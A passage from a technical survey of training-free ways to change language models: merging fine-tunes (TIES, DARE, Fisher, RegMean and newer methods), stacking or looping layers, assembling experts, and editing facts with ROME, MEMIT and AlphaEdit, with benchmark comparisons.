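In the main experiments, a TIES merge of seven T5-large fine-tunes averaged 76.9% on their text tasks, against 73.3% for task arithmetic. The separate fine-tunes averaged 88.8%, about 12 points above the TIES merge. When Yadav and colleagues removed one step at a time with the smaller T5-base, removing either trimming or the election lowered the score from 74.5% to about 73%, and leaving λ untuned lowered it to 72.0%. Tuning λ therefore mattered more than the election, the step TIES is best known for, but it requires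 validation data. For users without such data, they suggest keeping the largest 20% of parameter changes and setting λ to 1. On T5-base that fixed recipe scored 69.7%, below the 73.2% that task arithmetic scored with its own default.

Another test suggests how much better a merge could be. Yadav and colleagues trained one model on eleven tasks at once and used its signs, instead of elected ones, to merge the separate fine-tunes with TIES. The merged model's score rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. Much of the loss evidently comes from picking the wrong signs, but finding the right ones took the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid.

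### DARE: dropping changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, thinned out task vectors in a way that sounds much worse than trimming. DARE, for "drop and rescale", sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, whatever its size, and divides the survivors by 1−p:

τ̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ τ / (1 − p), where each entry of m is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0

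The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The method needs no data, and its only setting is p. The user then merges the thinned vectors with another method, usually task arithmetic or TIES.

With p = 0.5, each surviving entry doubles. Suppose one random draw keeps A's first two entries and B's second and third. The thinned vectors are (1.6, −0.2, 0, 0) and (0, 1.2, 0.4, 0), and their average is (0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0). This draw preserves A's large change to the first weight because B's opposing change was dropped. Another draw might keep A's last two entries and B's first and last, giving (0, 0, 0.8, 0) and (−1.0, 0, 0, 0.2), with an average of (−0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.1). Now the first weight moves in B's direction, and B's change to the second weight is lost. The average over all possible draws is (0.15, 0.25, 0.3, 0.05), which equals the plain average of the original vectors.

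For four weights this is a lottery. It can work in a large model because each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights, each multiplied by an input, so the random gains and losses partly cancel. Yu and colleagues show that with rescaling the expected output of a layer is unchanged:

E[ĥ] = h₀ + (1−p)·[1/(1−p)]·Δh = h₀ + Δh

h₀ is the base model's output and Δh is what fine-tuning added. The argument is correct, but it would hold equally for p = 0.999, so it can't explain why DARE succeeds at some drop rates and fails at others. That depends on the spread around the expected value. For one output, the variance is p/(1−p) times the sum of the squared contributions Δwⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is the j-th input. The multiplier is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. Larger models have more terms over which to average out the noise, which fits the finding that a 70-billion-weight mathematics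 model survived p = 0.99 while its 7- and 13-billion-weight siblings didn't.

Dropping entries also makes it rare for two vectors to change the same weight. At p = 0.9, both keep their change to a given weight only 1% of the time. This is the reason to expect DARE to help with merging. Yu and colleagues tested it on three fine-tunes of Llama-2-13B. The scores below are for following instructions (AlpacaEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

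| Model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction model | 67.2 | 2.2 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics model | – | 64.2 | – |
| Code model | – | – | 23.8 |
| All three, task arithmetic | 69.0 | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| All three, task arithmetic with DARE | 69.3 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| All three, TIES | 65.9 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
| All three, TIES with DARE | 72.5 | 58.0 | 29.3 |

The merged model had all three skills, which was striking in 2023, but DARE's contribution is less clear. It helped with instructions and code, especially under TIES, but made mathematics worse both times. Yu and colleagues highlight a 3.18% relative gain on GSM8K, to 66.26, from merging the instruction and mathematics models with DARE, but the same merge without DARE scored 66.34. They also highlight a 19.57% gain over the code model on another programming test, but the instruction model alone scored higher on that test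 than the merged model.

DARE and TIES rest on opposite ideas about which changes are worth keeping. Yu and colleagues found that dropping changes at random usually beat removing the smallest ones, particularly at high drop rates. They also found that rescaling doesn't help after the smallest changes are removed. With 70% of the changes removed this way, rescaling the rest cut a 7-billion-weight model's GSM8K score from 46.70 to 0.37. This makes sense, since the large changes were already contributing most of the effect before rescaling.

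DARE can fail when a fine-tuned model's weights differ too much from those of the model it is compared with. Yu and colleagues computed the task vector of WizardCoder, a coding model, from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, the further-trained version of Llama 2 that WizardCoder was fine-tuned from. Dropping 10% of the entries then reduced WizardCoder's HumanEval score from 63.41 to zero. The changes from Code Llama were usually within 0.0002, but those from Llama 2 often exceeded 0.01 because they included the effects of training on another 500 billion tokens. Anyone using DARE therefore needs to know which checkpoint a model was fine-tuned from.

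### Methods that use sample data

The methods so far select weight changes by size, by sign or at random. Running data through the parent models gives more direct evidence of which changes matter.

Fisher merging is a weighted average with a separate weighting for every parameter. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, give it as

θ⁽ʲ⁾ = Σᵢ λᵢFᵢ⁽ʲ⁾θᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ / Σᵢ λᵢFᵢ⁽ʲ⁾

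for the j-th weight. Fᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply parent i's predictions respond to a small change in that weight. To estimate it, the user takes examples from the parent's training data, computes the gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs, and averages the squares. In the example, if the first weight had a Fisher value of 4 in A and 1 in B, the merged change would be (4 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5)/5 = 0.54. A's change mostly survives because A is more sensitive there, and B still gets some say, unlike under TIES.

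Matena and Raffel merged five public BERT fine-tunes on each of three text tasks. Fisher merging beat plain averaging on all three and did about as well as running all five models and averaging their outputs. Estimating the Fisher values takes roughly as much computation as training on the same examples. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids most of that computation by reusing squared gradients that training software already keeps, and this shortcut did considerably better than ordinary Fisher merging on eight T5 fine-tunes. The shortcut only helps if whoever trained the parent models saved and shared the squared gradients.

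RegMean asks for something slightly different. For each layer, it looks for the matrix whose outputs come closest to A's outputs on A's inputs and to B's outputs on B's inputs. This is ordinary least-squares regression, so there is an exact solution, which Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, write as

W = (Σᵢ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σᵢ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ

Xᵢ contains the inputs that reach the layer when parent i processes its own data. If every parent has the same inputs, the formula reduces to plain averaging. The calculation needs one forward pass over the data and no gradients. Jin and colleagues found that the raw formula sometimes produced broken models, so they multiplied the off-diagonal entries of XᵢᵀXᵢ by 0.9, or by 0.1 for T5. *RegMean++* (2025) describes this adjustment as a penalty that keeps the merged layer close to the parents' layers.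 The "dataless" in the title means the person merging never sees the training examples, but someone still has to run each parent on suitable data and pass on the matrices XᵢᵀXᵢ, which together take up about as much space as the model.

The three averaging methods have a common form, as *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) brings out. Each solves

(Σᵢ Cᵢ)θ = Σᵢ Cᵢθᵢ

where Cᵢ expresses how much parent i's behaviour depends on each direction in weight space. Plain averaging treats all directions alike, Fisher merging gives each weight its own importance, and RegMean also accounts for inputs that tend to occur together.

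Better information about the parents didn't guarantee a better merge in the tests that Yadav and colleagues ran. These are average accuracies over seven text tasks for the T5 models and eight image tasks for the CLIP models, with validation data available for tuning:

| Method | T5-base | T5-large | CLIP, small | CLIP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher merging | 68.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 82.2 |
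| RegMean | 71.2 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 83.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Separate fine-tunes | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |

Both data-based methods beat plain averaging, but TIES, which uses no activations, beat both. Yadav and colleagues ran this comparison and also designed TIES, so independent comparisons deserve more weight.

Activation-informed merging, from Nobari and colleagues, is an adjustment that somebody can apply after any other method. It runs general text through the base model and records how strong each layer's inputs are. An error in a weight does more damage when its input is large, so the method shrinks the merged changes to those weights:

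θ = θ₀ + [1 − |A|(1−ω)]·Δ

Δ is the change that the other method proposed, and A is the input strength, scaled so that the strongest input in each layer has the value 1. Setting ω to 0 returns the weights with the strongest input to their base values, and setting it to 1 leaves every proposed change as it was. At ω = 0.4, a change of 0.8 becomes 0.32 where the input is strongest and about 0.75 where it is a tenth as strong. Nobari and colleagues tested this on the same kinds of Llama-2-13B fine-tunes that Yu and colleagues had merged, and report improvements of up to 40% on a benchmark, though a badly damaged merge has the most room to improve. Gains elsewhere have been smaller. *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a related method, reports 0.7% better accuracy than task arithmetic on a coding test for 1.5-billion-weight models, with answers 12%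 shorter.

### Newer methods, and whether they are still training-free

Several recent methods get information about the parents' training data without access to it. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, a 2025 paper, builds on the fact that each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a layer's current inputs to its weights, so the finished task vector is roughly a mixture of the layer's training inputs. The paper's method, WUDI-Merging, in effect replaces the sample inputs in RegMean with task vectors. It looks for a merged change that disturbs each parent's outputs as little as possible on that parent's training inputs.

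In *OptMerge*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. Their method first removes noise from each task vector by keeping only the main directions of the change in each matrix, assuming that the many weak directions carry little of what the model learned. It then adjusts the merged vector to reduce a loss calculated from how the task vectors interact, without using any examples. Earlier work had mostly merged image classifiers or language models for code and mathematics, so they also built a benchmark that covers skills such as reading charts, solving geometry problems and locating objects in pictures. It also includes merges of vision, audio and video models into one. They ran ten merging algorithms on the benchmark and report an average gain of 2.48% for their own. Models that combined several kinds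 of input did better than those with only one.

A gain of that size is useful, but it isn't a new level of ability. *SSAM* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that OptMerge still loses information when the parent models handle very different kinds of input, because its final step blends their weights directly.

OptMerge and WUDI-Merging are data-free, but they are not training-free by the definition used here, because both improve the merged weights through repeated optimisation steps. *Expert Merging* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also counts WUDI-Merging as training-based. The distinction matters less to someone with a few downloaded checkpoints, since both methods need no dataset or labels, only more computing than averaging does.

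Output-space projection goes the other way and uses data without training. Evans, in *Model Merging by Output Space Projection*, a 2026 case study from Oxford, gives every parent a separate multiplier for each row of a layer's change:

δ = D₁δ₁ + D₂δ₂ + … + D_Kδ_K

δₖ is parent k's change to the layer, and Dₖ is a diagonal matrix containing the multipliers. If every multiplier is 1/K, this is plain averaging. In the four-weight example, treating each weight as a row, multipliers of (1, 0, 1, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for B reproduce the TIES result. Instead of relying on a rule, the method chooses the multipliers that bring the merged model's outputs closest to target outputs on a set of calibration inputs. The targets can be correct answers or the fine-tuned models' own outputs. If the network responds to the changes in a straight line, finding the multipliers is a convex quadratic problem,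 which has a single lowest value that standard software can find directly. Nobody has to take gradient steps on the weights, so the method stays training-free.

The same calculation can be used to judge a merge in advance, by measuring how far the base model's outputs are from the targets and how much of that gap the available changes can close. In Evans's experiments on image classifiers and language models, merges that could close more of the gap had lower error. The method also had lower squared error than task arithmetic, soups and DARE, but that comparison favours it because it minimises squared error and the others don't. The straight-line assumption is a bigger worry. Task arithmetic works less well on CLIP's linear approximation than on CLIP itself, so the best multipliers for the approximation may not be the best for the real network.

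Another approach changes how the parents are trained. *MergOPT* (Yang et al., 2026) fine-tunes each parent so that its weights stay in a region where later merging does little damage. Merges of seven such parents scored 3.5% better on average, in relative terms, than merges of ordinary fine-tunes. The merging step can still be simple arithmetic, but the improvement comes from training, so only the people who fine-tune the parents can provide it.

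## Can a larger model be built by stacking layers or assembling experts?

Stacking layers or assembling experts produces a larger model, which often works, but it adds little that the parent models didn't already have. The merging methods in the previous section produce a model the same size as its parents, whereas layer stacking makes the network deeper and expert assembly makes it wider. Either can add tens of billions of parameters without any training, so the parameter count of such a model is a poor guide to how much training went into it.

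### Why a layer can run twice

A transformer layer doesn't replace its input. It computes an update and adds it:

x_new = x + F(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that the model holds for each token, called the residual stream, and F(x) is what the layer's attention and feed-forward modules add to it. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds to it, so the output of layer 50 has the right shape to go back into layer 45. Its content is also roughly right, because most of it was there before layers 45 to 50 made their additions.

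The repeated layer can still push the state too far. Suppose the state is a single number and a layer adds half of its current value, so that 4 becomes 6. The later layers have learned to expect 6, but running the layer twice gives them 9. To avoid this, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, make each of K passes add only a fraction of the update:

x ← x + (1/K)·F(x)

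With two passes, 4 becomes 5 and then 6.25, which is close to what the later layers expect. Chen and colleagues justify this damping with an analogy to differential equations, in which a layer takes one large step along a curve and several small steps follow the curve more accurately. The analogy explains why damped repetition does little harm, but it's less clear why repetition should help, since the later layers learned from the result of the large step and not from the exact curve. More accurate numerical solvers also did no better in their tests, which is surprising if the benefit comes from accuracy.

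Repeating layers without damping usually hurts performance. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested every block of consecutive layers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by running each block three times. Every choice lowered the score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. When Chen and colleagues ran a block six times without damping, the average score across 16 tests fell from 55.6% to 37.9%.

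### Goliath-120b

In November 2023 a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Alpindale, released Goliath-120b, which alternates slices of two fine-tunes of Llama 2 70B called Xwin and Euryale. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, gives its layer map, which works out as follows with layers numbered from 0:

| Slice | Parent | Layers copied | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xwin | 0–15 | 16 |
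| 2 | Euryale | 8–23 | 16 |
| 3 | Xwin | 17–31 | 15 |
| 4 | Euryale | 25–39 | 15 |
| 5 | Xwin | 33–47 | 15 |
| 6 | Euryale | 41–55 | 15 |
| 7 | Xwin | 49–63 | 15 |
| 8 | Euryale | 57–71 | 15 |
| 9 | Xwin | 65–79 | 15 |
| Total | | | 137 |

Each parent has 80 layers and about 70 billion weights, or nearly 0.9 billion per layer, so the merged model's 137 layers come to about 120 billion. At each join, the model goes back seven or eight layer positions and continues with the other parent's layers, so 57 of the 80 positions occur twice, once in Xwin's version and once in Euryale's.

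Ng tried Goliath informally and found it decent but no breakthrough. What impressed him was that it worked at all, because no layer had ever received the output of a later layer during training. That is a fair reading of what Goliath established. It isn't evidence that the extra 50 billion weights made the model better, which would take a comparison with Xwin, with Euryale and with an ordinary average of the two. The design also mixes two possible causes, since any improvement could come from the added depth or from combining different fine-tunes. (Akiba and colleagues later let an evolutionary search choose the layer order.)

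### Repeating the middle of one model

Ng removed the second cause by repeating layers within a single model, a method he calls RYS, for "Repeat Your Self". With setting (i, j), the model runs up to layer j−1, goes back to layer i, and continues to the end. Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model from Alibaba, has 3,240 such settings. Ng tested them on two gaming graphics cards in 2024, using two short sets of questions. In the first, the model had to give the results of huge multiplications and cube roots without any working, with partial credit for nearly correct digits. In the second, from EQ-Bench, it had to rate how strongly people in a described scene would feel certain emotions.

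The best setting was (45, 52), which runs layers 45 to 51 twice and raises the nominal size from 72 to 78 billion parameters. Ng applied it to an existing fine-tune of Qwen2-72B, and the result, RYS-XLarge, took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Ng reports the changes as percentages of the original model's scores, which makes them look larger than they are. The last column converts them to points.

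| Benchmark | RYS-XLarge | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
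| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

Ng never used these benchmarks in the search, so the gain isn't simply the result of picking the best of 3,240 tries. But the gain is only about one point over the 43.6 the model would have scored without repeated layers.

Ng also plotted the score change for every setting as a heatmap, with the start of the repeated block on one axis and the end on the other. Arithmetic improved over a large area, as long as the block ended before about layer 60. Repeating the first layers or any of the last 20 lowered the arithmetic score. The gains in judging emotions were patchier, with a good region around blocks from layer 45 to 55. Repeating a single layer almost never helped. Ng concluded from this that early layers translate text into an internal form, late layers translate it back, and the middle contains "circuits" of several layers that only work as a unit.

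### The 2026 follow-up

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers, and ran a much larger search. After scanning single blocks, Ng repeated each layer up to eight times and measured 3,024 combinations of several blocks. He then trained a small statistical model on the results to rank two million more candidates. Finally, he tested the best 397 settings from all these searches on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotional scenes.

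Four settings were the best for their size, and each was a single block in the middle of the network. Both tests are scored from 0 to 1.

| Layers repeated | Added layers | Arithmetic gain | Emotion gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
| 31–33 | 4.7% | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| 30–34 | 7.8% | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| 26–33 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

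The gains were roughly half as large on the larger test sets, and the arithmetic gain almost disappeared. During the search, which used only 16 questions of each kind, the best combination had gained 0.240 in total and the best single block 0.210. On the larger sets, no setting gained more than 0.129. Choosing the best of thousands of settings on 32 questions selects partly for luck, and the retest removed some of that effect.

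The table also counts against the idea of indivisible circuits, because repeating layer 33 alone gave 87% of the best total gain. Ng says the results support a small core unit around layers 30 to 34. A simpler reading is that one extra pass through a layer somewhere in the middle shifts the model's emotion ratings in a helpful direction, and that repeating more layers adds little.

Ng has better evidence for the broader idea that early, middle and late layers do different things. He compared the model's internal states for an English fact, an English poem and their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, a sentence was closer to its own translation than to the other sentence in the same language, and near the end of the network the opposite was true. Four sentences are too few to establish the pattern, but the result suggests why an early-middle layer can accept a state from the late-middle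 layers but not one from the end of the network. Ng reports a similar structure in Llama-3-70B, Phi-3 and GLM-4.7.

### Do other people get the same result?

Other people have also found that repeating some blocks helps the model and repeating others wrecks it. They agree less about which blocks help, and the gains tend to shrink as the tests get longer.

*One Layer, +12%*, by a hobbyist at Austin's Nerdy Things, is the closest rerun. It applied Ng's questions to all 667 settings of Qwen3-4B. Repeating layer 21 alone raised the combined score by 11.9%, and 14 of the 35 single-layer repeats beat the original. But it used the same 32 questions to choose the winners and to measure them, and Ng's retest shows how much such a gain can shrink.

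In *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026), repeating early layers of Mistral-7B-Instruct raised its score on a short reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, but these figures are consistent with a test of only 17 questions. On 250 questions, duplication lowered the model's score from 52.8% to 47.2%. It helped four models with 3 billion weights or fewer, by 0.4 to 10 points, and hurt both 7-billion-weight models. These results also need some caution, because the unmodified 3-billion-weight Qwen model scored 49.2% while the 1.5-billion-weight version scored 60.0%. The scoring rule looks for the expected answer anywhere in the text, so it may be measuring format as much as reasoning.

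Ng expected the opposite trend with size, since he thought that larger models have more clearly separated circuits. Researchers disagree about location too:

- Panuganti finds useful blocks in the first 10–25% of the layers and near the very end.
- Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicated only the attention part of layers and often got a boost from the initial ones.
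- *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found the best result from repeating layers 18–22 of one model, on one benchmark, and a collapse whenever a block crossed layer 6.
- Chen and colleagues and Lys and colleagues favour blocks near the middle, at roughly 40–60% of the network's depth.

The more careful studies use damped or averaged repetition, and their gains are small. Chen and colleagues tested 45 model-benchmark pairs. Accuracy rose by more than 0.3 points in 27 of them, stayed within 0.3 points in 12, and fell in the other six. The largest improvement on a dense model (one without experts) was 2.6 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro. In their cleanest test, they chose the layers in advance for a 30-billion-weight model, and accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Lys and colleagues averaged the looped states with the original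 ones and raised Gemma 2 2B's WinoGrande score from 68.75% to 69.53%, with a reported error of ±1.3 points. Most of their other gains were also within the error. Random noise of the same strength did slightly worse than looping, so repetition itself probably helps a little.

### Separating the stacking from the training

SOLAR-10.7B, released in December 2023, was built with a method its developers call depth up-scaling. They took two copies of one model, removed the last layers from the first copy and the first layers from the second, and stacked the second on top of the first. Removing these layers shortens the jump from later layers back to earlier ones where the copies join. The stacked network still performed worse than the original model, so they continued pretraining it until it performed better.

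SOLAR's final scores can't show how much the stacking contributed, because the original model might also have improved with the same training. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, made this comparison for looped models, which run the same stored layers again instead of keeping a copy. They gave each looped model a twin that had the same training without the loop. A very small model, with 113 million weights, gives the clearest breakdown:

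| Version of the small model | Loss on new text (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.308 |
| With the best loop added, no training | 3.306 |
| With 20% more training, no loop | 3.278 |
| With 20% more training through a loop | 3.273 |

Extra training alone gave 0.030 of the total improvement of 0.035. With Qwen3-8B, an untrained loop raised accuracy on GSM8K from 88.7% to 92.0%. After a short training run, however, the looped model and its unlooped twin scored within a point of each other on every benchmark, so light training could provide most of the improvement that came from the loop.

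Whether the loop helps seems to depend on the model's size. When Sukthanker and Cameron fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-weight model on reasoning examples, the looped version averaged 48.3% on two mathematics tests and its unlooped twin 44.2%. For models with 4 and 9 billion weights, the loop made no significant difference. Sukthanker and Cameron don't know why. The tests weren't too easy to show a difference, since the 9-billion-weight model scored up to 13 points higher than the 4-billion-weight one on the same benchmarks.

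These results don't transfer exactly to SOLAR. Two passes through a loop must share the same weights, whereas SOLAR's copied layers could change independently once training resumed, and by the end their weights differed. Copied layers add capacity only through this further training.

Models fine-tuned from RYS-XLarge provide weaker evidence of the same thing. Ng points out that in early 2026 they held the top four places on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Repeating layers had added about 1.1 points to the original model's score, and the best of the fine-tuned models scored 52.08, another 7.3 points higher. However, nobody gave the unstacked model the same fine-tuning, and Ng suspected that some leaderboard entries had been trained on the test questions.

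### Assembling experts from finished models

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are feed-forward modules. Each layer has several of them, and its router chooses which to use for each token. Mixtral, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time, according to Song and Zheng. If h is the current state of a token, the layer adds

y = Σ gᵢ·Eᵢ(h)

where Eᵢ is expert i, gᵢ is the share the router gives it, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. Developers normally train the experts and the router together. Somebody who has only finished fine-tunes can assemble a model of the same form:

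1. Choose several fine-tunes of one base model, such as one for code and one for medicine.
2. For everything outside the feed-forward modules, average the fine-tunes' weights or take them all from one model.
3. Copy each fine-tune's feed-forward modules unchanged, so that each fine-tune supplies one expert per layer.
4. Write a few sample prompts for each expert, run them through a model, and record the average state at each layer.
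5. Store these averages as the rows of the router. A token then goes to the experts whose rows its state matches best.

Suppose the state has two numbers, and the router's row is (1, 0) for code and (0, 1) for medicine. A token with state (0.9, 0.2) then scores 0.9 for code and 0.2 for medicine. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into shares, gives the code expert 67% and the medical expert 33%.

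This router chooses experts by how closely a prompt resembles text from their field, even when another expert would be more useful. A prompt about calculating a drug dose resembles medical text, but the mathematics expert might do better on it. A trained router learns from such mistakes because training rewards choices that improve the prediction. The experts also use attention weights that don't exactly match those of their own fine-tunes. A shared base model limits the damage from this mismatch, for the same reasons that it makes averaging possible.

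Routing can be fragile even when the router was fully trained. When Chen and colleagues repeated a block of layers in mixture-of-experts models, small changes in the model's internal state sent tokens to different experts on each pass. Repeating a block lowered Moonlight-16B's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, by 1.45 points. Repeating each layer separately, with its choice of experts held fixed, instead raised the score by 0.51 points. A router made from a handful of prompts has not been trained to handle such shifts. To justify its size, an assembled model with an untrained router should at least beat a plain average of the same fine-tunes, which is smaller and takes less compute to run.

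Sparse upcycling starts from a single model instead of several. Its developers copy the feed-forward module several times, add a router with random weights, and continue training the whole model. Before that training, all the experts are identical. If the router's shares add up to 1, then

y = g₁E(h) + g₂E(h) = E(h)

and the new model computes exactly what the old one did, however many experts it has. The parameter count has multiplied and the capability hasn't changed at all. Everything that sparse upcycling gains must therefore come from the training that follows, which lets the copies specialise.

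Branch-Train-MiX comes closer to assembly. It trains copies of one model separately on different subjects, turns their feed-forward modules into experts and averages the remaining weights, which resembles the five steps above. It then fine-tunes the combined model, including the router, so that the parts learn to work together. Its results are therefore evidence for separate training followed by joint training, and don't show how well the experts work with a router made from sample prompts.

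### What the extra parameters cost

A repeated layer needs no additional memory for weights if the software runs the stored copy twice, as Ng did in his searches. It always needs more computation. Running m of a model's N layers again multiplies the cost of each token by about

(N + m)/N

RYS-XLarge nominally needs 1.09 times as much computation per token as the model it was built from, and Goliath needs 1.71 times as much as one of its parents. Each added pass through a layer also enlarges the cache that stores information about earlier tokens. On one H100 graphics processor, Sukthanker and Cameron found that loops nominally needing 1.25 times the computation slowed each token by 22–26% and reduced total output by about a fifth.

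Unlike stacking layers, assembling experts increases memory use more than computation. Suppose a model with 9 billion weights has 6 billion in its feed-forward modules. Assembling four such models gives 3 + 4×6 = 27 billion weights, all of which normally have to be in memory. If the router picks two experts per token, each token uses only 3 + 2×6 = 15 billion of them. The assembled model needs three times the memory of one parent and about 1.7 times the computation.

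The available comparison suggests that a stacked model doesn't perform like a naturally larger one. Sukthanker and Cameron compared a looped Qwen3-8B with the unmodified Qwen3-14B, which took about 1.3 times as long to run. The two scored about the same on GSM8K, but on the harder MATH-500 the larger model reached 80.2% and the looped one 76.6%. A more elaborate loop, chosen for quality rather than speed, ran more slowly than Qwen3-14B and still scored lower on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. The larger model is the better choice unless there isn't enough memory for it, in which case looping is worth considering.

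## What can direct edits to one model's weights change?

A direct edit can make a model give a new answer to a chosen question almost every time. Getting the model to use that answer in other contexts is much harder, and a few thousand such edits can ruin the model. Subtracting a task vector is less precise because it weakens a whole behaviour instead of changing one fact, but it often does little other damage.

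### Where a fact seems to sit

Before editing any facts, Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves them. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", and then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring a feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for an attention output.

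ROME therefore edits W, the second matrix of a feed-forward module, as a lookup table. The input vector to W for a subject is called the key, k, and the output vector is called the value, v.

### How ROME rewrites one fact

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME (rank-one model editing) takes three steps:

1. It finds the key, k\*, which is the average input to W at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
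2. It finds the value. A gradient search looks for the vector v\* that minimises −log P(Paris) + D. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes a more likely answer. D measures how much the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" have changed, so that the Space Needle moves to Paris without ceasing to be a tower.
3. It changes the matrix with a formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

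C describes how strongly ordinary text activates each input of W, and which inputs it activates together. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Of the many changes to W that would achieve this, this one alters the matrix's outputs on ordinary text the least, measured by squared error.

For example, suppose W has two inputs and one output, with weights (3, 1). The key (1, 1) gives an output of 4, and the new value is 10. In ordinary text, the first input has an average square of 4 and the second has an average square of 1. The formula then adds (1.2, 4.8), making the weights (4.2, 5.8), so the key gives 10. Adding 3 to each weight would also give 10, but the average squared change to ordinary outputs would be 45 instead of 28.8.

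When people call ROME a closed-form method, the description fits only the third step, since the value still comes from gradient descent.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they wrote for the purpose. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Facts about similar subjects left intact |
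|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning also taught the new answer, but the answer spread to subjects that should not have changed. ROME mostly avoided this. Its edits work in only one direction, though, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

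### Thousands of facts at once

ROME stores one fact at a time. The same group's next method, MEMIT, stores many together. As *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes it, MEMIT runs a separate gradient search for each fact, then spreads the resulting changes over several layers so that no single matrix has to change much. For each matrix, the basic solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

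The columns of K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, and K₀ contains the keys of facts to preserve. The searches take a lot of computing. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) allowed up to 25 gradient steps per fact and needed about 9 hours for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, or roughly three seconds per fact.

MEMIT's formula discourages damage to the preserved facts but does not forbid it, and small errors build up when somebody applies one batch of edits after another. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule the damage out. They collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looked for directions that those keys hardly use, called the null space. A projection matrix P then removes every part of the edit that lies outside it:

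(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Suppose ordinary text used only the first input in the two-weight example. Ignoring a term that limits the size of the edit, AlphaEdit would add (0, 6) to the weights, and the outputs for ordinary text would not change.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6%, so AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model. The theorem covers only the sampled keys, and because real keys have small components in nearly every direction, Fang and colleagues had to treat directions with very small components as unused. On CounterFact's questions about similar subjects, AlphaEdit lowered Llama 3's score from 89.5% to 67.9%.

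### Does the model learn the fact?

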